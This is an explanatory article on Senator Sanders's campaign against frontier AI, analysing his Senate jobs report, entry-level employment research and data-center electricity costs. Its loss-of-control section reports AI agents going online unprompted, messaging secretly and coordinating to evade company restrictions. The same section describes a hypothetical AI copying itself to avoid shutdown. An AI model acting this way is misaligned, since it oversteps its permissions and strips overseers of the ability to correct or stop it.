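# The progressive populist turn against AI and what it means for work on loss of control

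## What is the progressive turn against AI, and how did it develop?

The progressive turn against AI is a movement on the US left, led by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, that opposes how a few very large companies are building AI. Since October 2025, Sanders and his allies have argued that AI will wipe out jobs, that its data centers burden the places that host them, and that it gives a few billionaires even more power. During 2026, Sanders increasingly emphasized a fourth argument, that advanced AI may escape human control, and by September he was proposing to ban its most powerful form outright.

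Sanders is an independent senator who sits with the Democrats. He calls himself a democratic socialist and has twice run for the Democratic presidential nomination. He began his campaign on AI from his post on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which handles federal law on work, unions, schools and public health. Republicans held the Senate in 2025 and 2026, so Sanders was the committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority side. A ranking member cannot decide which bills the committee votes on, but can release a "minority staff report", which the minority's employees write and the committee never votes on. Sanders's AI campaign opened with one of these reports, so it presents his office's case and is not a finding of the Senate.

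### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, along with the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training and running these models takes enormous processing power, called compute, which comes from thousands of specialized chips housed in data centers. Data centers need land, electricity and often water for cooling, so a dispute over a building site can also be a dispute over AI itself. A data-center moratorium, a legal halt to building or expanding these facilities, may come from a town council worried about power bills or from a senator who wants to slow AI down everywhere.

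Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Legislators define the term in different ways, and Sanders's ban sets a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to a system that either matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

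Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. A small-scale example from July 2026 involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. One message read, "We should obey collective". OpenAI did notice, though it took nearly two weeks. In a full loss of control, noticing would not help because, for example, engineers would try to shut the system down and find that it had already copied itself elsewhere.

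### Who worries about what

Safety advocates are people and groups concerned mainly with catastrophe from frontier AI, above all loss of control. They start from the technical problem that nobody has a reliable way to make sure a system more capable than its makers keeps doing what they want. Many of these advocates come from computer science. *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*, in The New Republic, reports that Sanders has sought out some of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak more openly about the technology's dangers, and staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Safety advocates' worry predates the present politics. In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures called on AI labs to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

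Unions are concerned first with jobs. The heads of the AFL-CIO (the main US federation of unions), the United Auto Workers and the American Federation of Teachers joined Sanders at a press conference on the risks to workers, as Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. The main concern for environmental groups is where data centers are built and what they do to the area. One supporter of the moratorium bill told the progressive news outlet Common Dreams that data centers were "sucking up precious water resources, paving over farmland" and driving climate change. Critics of corporate power focus first on who owns AI. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, spoke of a "new gilded age" under tech billionaires at an event with Sanders, whose office reposted the remarks in *‘Slow this thing down’*.

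These groups can sign the same letter, but different things would satisfy them. A good contract might settle the union's complaint, and a data center with its own clean power supply might settle much of the town's. Neither would address the safety advocates' fear, because fair wages and clean power don't make a system that nobody can stop any less dangerous. Conversely, an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would go a long way toward solving the control problem, but a critic of corporate power might consider it the worst possible outcome.

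### From the jobs report to the "national emergency"

The campaign moved quickly, with a new demand every few months.

- October 6, 2025: Sanders releases the HELP minority staff report, which warns that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years.
- December 16, 2025: Sanders calls for a national moratorium on building data centers, "likely becoming the first member of Congress to do so", in the words of Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*.
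- March 25, 2026: Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announce a bill to impose that moratorium until Congress passes national safeguards.
- June 18, 2026: Sanders introduces a bill to give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.
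- September 3, 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announce a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- December 2, 2026: Sanders tells the Senate that AI is a national emergency.

In December 2025, Sen. Bernie Sanders became the first lawmaker to take up campaigners' demand for a halt to data center construction, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a Guardian article that his office reposted. He objected to the speed of development, writing in a post that Futurism reproduced in *If We Don't Get It* that a halt would "give democracy a chance to catch up". Two months later, Denver's mayor announced a moratorium for the city. Sanders's office responded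 with a statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, in which he recalled that people had first taken his own proposal for a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea".

The December 2 declaration changed no law. Only a president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. The superintelligence bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when the new Congress meets.

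The place of loss of control in the argument did change over these fourteen months. Sanders had voiced the fear before the ban. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, a Fox News opinion piece written after the March bill, Sanders raised it at the very end, after jobs, the working week, children, democracy and privacy, and called it "last, but certainly not least". By December it had become central. Curi (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, read the prepared speech as the start of a political playbook for 2028 in which the stakes include human survival as well as the economy.

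### What is old in this politics, and what is new

Sanders's criticism of AI targets billionaires he was already attacking. When the jobs report came out, he named Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos and called them "the same handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*). He had spent much of that year denouncing the same men on his "Fighting Oligarchy" speaking tour. The New Republic calls the AI fight a natural outgrowth of that work. Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America’s unlikely AI oracle*, noted that Sanders had only changed "oligarchs" to "AI oligarchs".

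Many of the remedies are old too. The October report proposed a shorter working week, seats for workers on company boards, easier union organizing, traditional pensions, an end to stock buybacks and a "robot tax" on firms that replace people with machines. Apart from the robot tax, much of the list could have appeared in any Sanders platform of the past decade.

The progressive turn against AI also draws on the memory of free trade. In the Fox News piece, Sanders compares the promises about AI with those of the 1990s, when business leaders told workers that free trade would create jobs and raise wages. He opposed both NAFTA, the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and the law that made normal trade relations with China permanent. He writes that the true goal of those deals was to shut American factories and move the work to places where labor was cheap. That motive is hard to prove, but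 the lesson he draws doesn't depend on it. Workers in factory towns heard the assurances first and then waited for help, much of which never arrived. The moratorium reverses that order by requiring safeguards before construction resumes.

The form of the December speech also has a precedent. In 2010, Sanders held the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours to oppose a deal to extend tax cuts for the wealthy. The deal passed, but the speech made him a national figure. Several of his AI bills look like messaging bills, which legislators introduce to state a position even though the bills have little chance of passing. In the spring of 2026, The New Republic described him as trying less to pass a law than to start a conversation.

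The turn against AI has a new audience because AI threatens people with degrees and office jobs as well as the kind of factory workers hit by deindustrialization. Hayward suspects that obsolescence could radicalize these professionals more than poverty would. Sanders is also courting conservatives. He writes for Fox News, laments that young people count AI companions among their closest friends, and argues that work is part of human fulfillment even if the government replaces lost wages. He often cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives.

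The call for prohibition is also new. For most of his career, Sanders has wanted to tax wealth, share it and regulate the people who hold it. The June bill fits that pattern, since it would give the public half of something that keeps growing. A permanent ban on superintelligence breaks with the pattern because it rests on the view that no one, including the public, should own that kind of AI. This argument comes much more from Hinton than from the labor movement.

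This borrowing puts Sanders in an odd position toward the executives. In the Fox News piece, he quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling AI "a general labor substitute for humans", as proof of what the industry intends to do to workers. In his office's release announcing the moratorium bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), he quotes Amodei again, this time to support the case for caution, along with Musk, who had spoken of having "a lot of AI nightmares". Sanders is relying on the judgment of the same men he accuses. That can be consistent, since an admission that hurts the speaker deserves more trust than a boast, but it is a lot to expect an audience to accept when it has just heard that these people will say anything for money. Hayward, who admires Sanders's instincts here, still allows that the executives' claims may be "too large and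 too strange ever to be realised".

### "AI populists"

The name for this politics comes from one of its practitioners, Greg Casar, who represents Austin. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a bloc of more than 100 House members, and will lead it again in the new Congress, as Birenbaum (2026) reported in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*. In 2025 he joined Sanders at several Texas stops on the anti-oligarchy tour. His message then was economic. He called for a higher minimum wage and higher taxes on the richest, and said little about social issues, according to The Texas Tribune's *Progressive Rep. Greg Casar has a playbook he wants Democrats to use* (2025).

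Casar has since applied the same approach to AI. In a 2026 interview, he said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists" who "stand with working people who know in their gut" that AI, as things stand, will turn a few billionaires into trillionaires and leave millions of Americans poorer, less safe and less free (recalled in Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). He lists economic harm first, which suggests it is his main concern, and "less safe" could mean almost anything.

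AI populism is politics that sets ordinary people against the companies and billionaires building AI, and it exists on the right as well as the left. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, attacks the "broligarchs" of Silicon Valley and joined more than 60 Trump allies in asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Straight Arrow News, in *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, found that he and Casar largely agree on the problem but want very different solutions. Casar wants Congress to limit concentrated power by law, while Bannon wants a president to use presidential power against the industry.

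### The question in dispute

Populist anger at AI could help safety advocates turn the fear of losing control into law, or it could push that fear to the edge of a fight about other things. In 2023 they asked for a six-month pause and did not get it. Now a senator with a national following and the chair of a large House caucus want a permanent ban, and they have more public anger behind them than any open letter from scientists ever stirred up. But most of that anger began with paychecks, power bills and resentment of the very rich, and politicians can address those grievances without making any AI system easier to control. Sanders, for example, is in line to chair HELP in the new Congress, where he can call hearings on AI and work whenever he likes, but the bill on superintelligence belongs to a different committee.

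## How did the Senate report arrive at nearly 100 million lost jobs, and does the estimate hold up?

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, predicts the loss of 97 million American jobs, or about six in ten. It bases this number on a language model's guesses about which parts of each job a machine could do within ten years. The number doesn't hold up as a forecast, because a machine that can do some of a person's tasks won't necessarily replace that person. But young people are finding it harder to get into several kinds of work that AI does well, and AI is probably part of the reason.

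### From task lists to 97 million jobs

The staff started with O\*NET, a Labor Department database that describes what people do at work. It lists 867 occupations, and the staff found detailed tasks for 774 of them, 15,638 tasks in all. O\*NET classes a task as "core" if most workers in the occupation consider it relevant and fairly important, and as "supplemental" otherwise. Of the tasks the staff found, 11,905 were core and 3,733 were supplemental.

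They then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether any sort of machine, from chatbots to factory equipment, could do each task in the next ten years. The four possible answers were that machines could not do the task, could do it with a human in the loop (a person who supervises or approves the work), could do part of it, or could do all of it.

The staff then combined the ratings into one automation score per occupation, counting each core task twice as much as a supplemental one. They converted that score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied the percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

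For drivers of heavy trucks, the staff give a displacement rate of 47 percent and a loss of 1,031,940 jobs. Dividing the job loss by the displacement rate gives about 2.2 million drivers, the size of the workforce they started from.

The same check shows that the staff probably counted one workforce twice. They list home health aides (40 percent, 1,574,601 jobs) and personal care aides (25 percent, 973,098 jobs) as separate occupations, but both lines imply a workforce of about 3.9 million, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single combined count for the two. The double counting would inflate the total by between 1 million and 1.6 million jobs. That is small next to 97 million, but it suggests that nobody checked the table very closely.

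The table also shows that much of the estimate depends on robots. The 20 occupations with the largest losses account for 32 million jobs, and about two-thirds of those are in work that people do with their hands or face to face, such as serving fast food, stocking shelves, cleaning buildings and nursing. Chatbots can't do the physical parts of this work, so these losses would happen on schedule only if cheap, capable robots spread through restaurants, warehouses and hospitals within the decade.

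### The step without a formula

The method is weakest where it converts a score into a share of workers. The staff say they made this conversion but give no formula, and they don't explain how much a task counts if a machine could do it partially or only under supervision.

A truck driver's listed tasks, for example, include driving, inspecting the vehicle, keeping logs and securing the load. If software took over the logs and inspections, every truck would still need a driver and no jobs would have to disappear, but if it took over the driving, most of the jobs could go even though people still did all the other tasks. A score of 47 percent is compatible with either outcome. Treating 47 percent of the tasks as 47 percent of the jobs assumes that employers can give the remaining work to fewer people and that customers want no more trucking than before.

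A list of tasks also leaves out how long each one takes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) criticizes government reports, including Sanders's, for this omission. It estimates the hours workers spend on each task and uses them to recalculate how exposed each occupation is to AI. AI could help with 44 percent of massage therapists' tasks, but these tasks, such as treatment plans and records, fill only 16 percent of the working day. For actuaries, AI could help with 37 percent of the tasks, which take up 89 percent of the time. Weighting tasks by time removed 11 of the 25 occupations that rank as most exposed under the usual weighting. Two of those 11, customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks, account for 3.7 million of the lost jobs in the Senate report's estimate.

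This doesn't yield a corrected total, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reweighted a different set of ratings. Their estimates of task hours also rest partly on a language model's ranking of which tasks take longer, which they checked against small groups of workers in five occupations. They found that counting the time spent on each task lowers exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed ones. Applied to the Senate's ratings, the same correction would probably shrink the total and would certainly change which jobs rank highest.

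Several other things are missing from the calculation:

- Cost. An employer replaces a cashier only if the machine is cheaper, including the expense of installing it and reorganizing the work around it.
- Demand. When a service gets cheaper, people may buy more of it, and a firm may then need as many workers as before.
- New jobs. The 97 million is a count of jobs replaced, with nothing subtracted for jobs that AI creates.
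- Law and contracts. The staff themselves praise dockworkers for negotiating protection against automation, but nothing in the method allows for such agreements.

The staff's answer on new jobs is that there is no point in retraining a laid-off factory worker as a programmer if AI does the programming too. This is the best argument in the report. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new work as quickly as people can, that history is less reassuring. This is a reason to worry about the long run, but the staff did not use it to calculate their estimate.

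The staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and write that their analysis shows "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Axios reported the number without that warning in *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*. Sanders wrote on the day of the release that AI and robotics "will allow corporate America to wipe out tens of millions of decent-paying jobs".

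Besides the model's ratings, the staff collected what large companies tell investors. Some of this is good evidence that companies plan to do more with fewer people. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expected headcount in its operations division to fall by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent, though that decline is far slower than the Senate estimate would require. Other examples are weaker. In their summary, the staff quote UnitedHealth as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls". In the full sentence, which appears in a later table, AI directs those calls "to the best resource", which sounds like routing them rather than answering them. The count of 27,000 layoffs at Amazon begins in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month of the year.

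### What the earlier study measured

The staff adapted their method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models by researchers at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study measured task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or help with. It counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without a loss of quality.

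A task can meet that test and still need a person. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, and they did not predict how fast employers would adopt it. They estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and that 19 percent had jobs in which at least half were. The Senate staff asked about automation instead of time saved, added robots, set a ten-year limit and converted the answer into lost jobs, and each change took the result further from what Eloundou and colleagues had tried to measure.

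The earlier study also shows how much a missing formula can hide. Its main measure gives full weight to tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself and half weight to tasks that would need extra software:

exposure = direct tasks + 0.5 × tasks needing extra software

That formula produces the 19 percent figure. If the second group gets no weight, human raters put only 3 percent of workers in jobs with more than half of their tasks exposed. If it gets full weight, the share rises to as much as 49 percent. *GPTs are GPTs* shows which choice produced each figure. The Senate staff faced a similar choice about partial automation, but their report doesn't show which choice produced its estimate.

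Relying on one model as the judge is another problem. Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate tasks, and on their main measure the two agreed only about 66 percent of the time. The researchers also warned that GPT-4's answers changed with the wording of the instructions. The Senate staff describe no human check of their model's ratings. Those ratings also depended on guesses about ten years of future technology, so they could be too high or too low. A newer model might well rate more of the tasks as fully automatable.

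### Amodei's forecast is narrower and sooner

The staff support their number by citing Dario Amodei, who predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. His forecast describes a different event from theirs, though the two sound similar.

Amodei's prediction was about junior office workers, whose work is mostly reading, writing and calculating, so automating it wouldn't require robots. His deadline is also much closer, between May 2026 and May 2030, and he gave an unemployment rate, which the government publishes every month. The Senate estimate covers nearly the whole workforce and runs to 2035. Even then it would be hard to test, because nobody counts "jobs replaced" and a replaced worker may have found another job.

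Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, far below the range Amodei predicted, though his window has more than three years left. His prediction about junior workers deserves to be taken more seriously than the one about the overall rate, because researchers have found the clearest signs of trouble among junior workers.

### Fewer young people are getting hired

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They use records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms, which employ 3.5 to 5 million people at a time, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compare how employment has changed in each group for workers of different ages.

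Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, released in August 2025, reported a 13 percent decline, but it adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so that figure isn't comparable with the other two.

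Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than firing the ones they had. The declines were steepest where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or growing where they use it more as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they pick up on the job, which would put new graduates at a disadvantage to experienced colleagues.

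None of this amounts to mass job loss, as the Stanford economists say explicitly. Total employment at the firms they follow rose by about 6 percent over the period, and employment in even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Early-career workers made up only 7.4 percent of the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall would equal less than 1.5 percent of all jobs.

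Whether AI caused the gap is still disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which hurt hiring in technology and other fields that are also exposed to AI. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues in reply that rates explain the fall in overall hiring better than the fall in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

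Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the decline in entry-level hiring. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms that went remote may have stopped hiring them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes a study by Lambert and Schindler of job postings and new hires in four countries, which found that remote work explained the decline in entry-level employment better than AI did. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can do (the correlation in their data was 0.7). The Stanford gap remains when the economists control for remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the latest results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar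 and Chen (2026) call the patterns descriptive and say that they can't yet settle the cause.

Studies using government survey data conflict. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. People in those occupations aren't losing their jobs any faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones, which fits the slow hiring in the Stanford results. An earlier study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, which Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* contrasts with the Stanford results, found that unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations.

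*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, the first months after graduation for a class that many executives had expected to struggle. It found no spike in the graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change these results.

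Stanford's result and this one could both be right. A graduate who hoped to write software but instead manages a restaurant counts as employed in the survey. In the payroll data, the same person counts as one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation and one more in a less exposed one. This is still a loss, since the degree may have cost a lot and the first job shapes later ones, but it is different from having no work.

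Evidence from abroad is also mixed. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, concluded that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues, which found that online job postings fell in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, after ChatGPT's release.

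### The wider job market at the end of 2026

In the same month as the Senate report, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, published a study of the whole labor market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the most at-risk occupations would fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that they found broad stability instead. This is strong evidence against large job losses up to mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about young workers, who are too few to shift the overall mix of occupations.

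A year later, economists at the Federal Reserve Board still described AI's effects on the labor market as "small and somewhat mixed". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) published that judgment in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* in November, but had done most of the analysis in June. They also found that most firms were using AI only lightly or not at all. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) likewise put actual use at a fraction of what was already feasible. Low use helps to explain why the effects are small, but they could grow if firms catch up.

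The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the government cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. Unemployment still fell slightly. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that it fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. A low unemployment rate can therefore leave out people who have given up looking for work.

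AI is not the obvious cause, however. The largest loss was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where language models have had little effect. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, with help from spending on AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation, and one economist Rainey quotes thought employers had run out of people to hire. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, raise the possibility that AI is slowing hiring without raising unemployment. That would match what the Stanford and Cleveland economists found, but monthly totals alone can't confirm it.

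Employers would have to replace about 800,000 jobs a month on average to reach 97 million in ten years. A stable total number of jobs doesn't disprove the estimate, because the Senate staff didn't claim that the losses would be even, and new jobs can mask the loss of old ones. But it does mean that nearly all of the losses would still have to come, and faster than 800,000 a month on average.

### What economists expect

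For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the economy to stay close to its existing trends. Their reasons included the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers.

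The researchers also asked the economists about a rapid-progress scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a company as well as a very competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. The economists gave this a 14 percent chance. If it happened, their median forecast was that labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall to AI, or about 10 million jobs.

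That is about a tenth of the Senate figure, over a much longer period, in a scenario where AI advances faster than most of the economists expect. The two numbers measure different things, since a worker who loses one job and finds another stays in the labor force, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. Even with participation at 45.5 percent, the pessimistic end of the economists' range, the labor force would be smaller by roughly 47 million people from all causes, including retirement.

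Economists have no special record of predicting technology, and the survey closed before most of the advances of 2026. Some might now give the rapid scenario a probability well above 14 percent. Their employment forecast for that scenario is harder to dismiss, because it assumes the capabilities that worried the Senate staff.

### Which remedies need the forecast to be right?

The staff's most prominent proposals are a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large corporations, and rules requiring large companies to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock and at least 45 percent of board seats. The staff also want to end tax breaks for automation, raise the minimum wage to at least $17 an hour and strengthen unemployment insurance.

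The case for giving workers stock and board seats doesn't depend on the forecast or on any view about AI. It is that owners have taken most of the gains from fifty years of rising productivity. Both policies would work worse if the forecast came true, because they benefit a company's workers, and a firm that had replaced most of its workers would share its profits with only the few who remained. The Senate staff partly address this by proposing that workers laid off because of AI receive severance in stock. The public stake that Sanders proposed in June 2026 avoids the problem by giving the shares to everyone.

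The shorter week depends on AI in a different way, because paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours' work raises the cost of each hour by 25 percent. Unless AI makes workers that much more productive, a company has to raise prices, accept lower profits or hire fewer people. The staff defend the policy as fair, arguing that past productivity growth has already earned workers the time off. But with unemployment at 4 percent, work mostly isn't scarce, so the policy makes sense as a way to share out work only if that changes.

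The robot tax depends most on the forecast. The staff describe it as an excise tax on AI and automation, with the proceeds going to displaced workers, but they set no rate and don't define what counts as a robot. If companies replace tens of millions of people, the tax could raise a great deal of money when it is most needed, but if AI mainly helps people do their jobs better, it would penalize tools that make them more productive. In the survey, 45.9 percent of economists opposed a similar idea, a tax on compute. The case for ending tax breaks for automation is stronger. The staff cite research showing that the tax code already favors machines over workers, and removing that advantage would be reasonable even if AI's effects stayed small.

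Little on the list would help the people who the evidence shows are struggling. Unemployment insurance generally requires a record of past earnings, so a graduate who has never been hired gets nothing. The staff's proposal to make companies report layoffs caused by automation would fill a gap in the data, but it would miss firms that stop hiring 23-year-olds without laying anyone off. The survey's economists preferred job retraining, which 71.8 percent of them supported, but that might not help much either if employers won't give trained beginners a first job.

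### A report about labor

The staff wrote about who gets paid and who decides, and did not argue that people might lose control of AI. Their scenario requires controllable AI, since corporations can replace 97 million workers only with machines that do what corporations want.

Superintelligence appears once in the report, in a quotation from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who told investors that it was "now in sight" and that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". A safety advocate would have made those two remarks the focus of a report, but the Senate staff put them in a table beside Meta's layoffs, profits and executive pay. Elsewhere, the staff write that software engineers are creating replacements "who in turn could create their own replacements". Safety advocates most fear a similar process, in which AI builds more capable AI with less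 and less human involvement, but the staff mention it as a threat to the engineers' jobs.

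## Why did data centers become the target, and are the local complaints justified?

Data centers became the target because they are the one part of the AI industry that needs local permission. Some of the complaints against them are justified. In the grid region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, demand from data centers, including many not yet built, has pushed up household electricity bills. Nationally, the evidence up to 2024 shows small effects on bills, with both increases and decreases. Critics often exaggerate water use, but noise and gas turbines can be serious problems for people who live nearby. Data centers create few permanent jobs, though they can bring in a lot of tax revenue.

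### A building needs permission

A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people without asking any local official. But to build a data center to run that model, it may have to ask a county board to rezone farmland, get an air permit for backup generators, arrange a water supply, and wait for a utility to get approval for new power lines. Many of these steps involve a public hearing, and the board members who vote on the rezoning live in the county and have to face its voters.

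People who object to a data center can attend a public hearing on its rezoning, but there is no comparable hearing for an AI model. A procedural error alone can stop a project. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for more than 30 data centers beside the Manassas battlefield, because the county had not given proper public notice of the hearing.

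Opponents of a data center also don't have to agree about AI. A neighbor who fears noise from the cooling fans and one who fears superintelligence can both ask the board to vote no.

### How a data center reaches a household bill

In most of the US, regulators let a utility collect enough money to cover its costs and earn a profit on what it has built. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a literature review from Columbia University, explains the calculation:

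allowed revenue = rate base × allowed rate of return + operating expenses

The rate base is the value of the utility's plants, lines and substations after depreciation. A new line for a data center adds to it, so the utility earns more by building. Regulators then divide the allowed revenue among groups of customers. According to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026), costs shift onto households mainly because regulators pool the costs of generation and transmission and divide them by measures such as how much electricity each group uses at the busiest hour. Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's residential customers before regulators, complained that those customers were bearing $2 billion of a $22 billion set of transmission projects, with few data centers in the state to help pay.

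Households can also pay more without any new power line, because data centers buy power in the same markets. The clearest example is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions for capacity, which is a commitment by power plants to be available when demand peaks. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, and the last accepted offer sets the price for all of them. Extra demand therefore raises the price of the capacity that households were already using.

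Shenstone-Harris, Mattioda and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of PJM’s Capacity Market Price Surge*, worked out what this meant for customers of Pepco, the utility that serves Washington:

- For the year beginning June 2024, capacity in Pepco's area cost $49.49 per megawatt per day. A year later it cost $269.92.
- The average household's bill rose by about $10 a month, or 9 percent.
- The increase of $220.43 per megawatt-day is about $6.70 a month per kilowatt, so $10 is what a home would pay if it needed about 1.5 kilowatts at the peak.

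Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $16.6 billion of the $30.8 billion from that auction and the next to existing and forecast data centers, Utility Dive reported. At that share, data centers would account for a little over $5 of the household's $10.

Supply was also short because old plants were retiring, new ones were waiting for a grid connection, and PJM had changed how it rated the reliability of each plant. PJM had also left two power plants near Baltimore out of the auction, which may have raised the cost by as much as $5 billion, according to *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices* from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel. Each of these estimates compares the actual price with what it would have been if one thing had been different, so they can overlap and shouldn't be added together.

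Prices have since stayed at a cap that PJM agreed on with state governors. In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt-day, or $16.4 billion for the year. The monitor attributed 38 percent of that to data centers. Fortune (2026) reported that the price would have reached $554.72 without the cap. PJM (2026) pointed out that customers won't pay auction prices for the whole $16.4 billion, because some utilities own plants or have contracts that protect them.

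According to Utility Dive, the monitor traced $6.5 billion in costs from the December 2025 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for sites that nobody had built yet. If developers cancel those sites, households will have paid to reserve power for nothing. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates have asked PJM to postpone the auction planned for December 2026 until it takes data centers out of the forecast.

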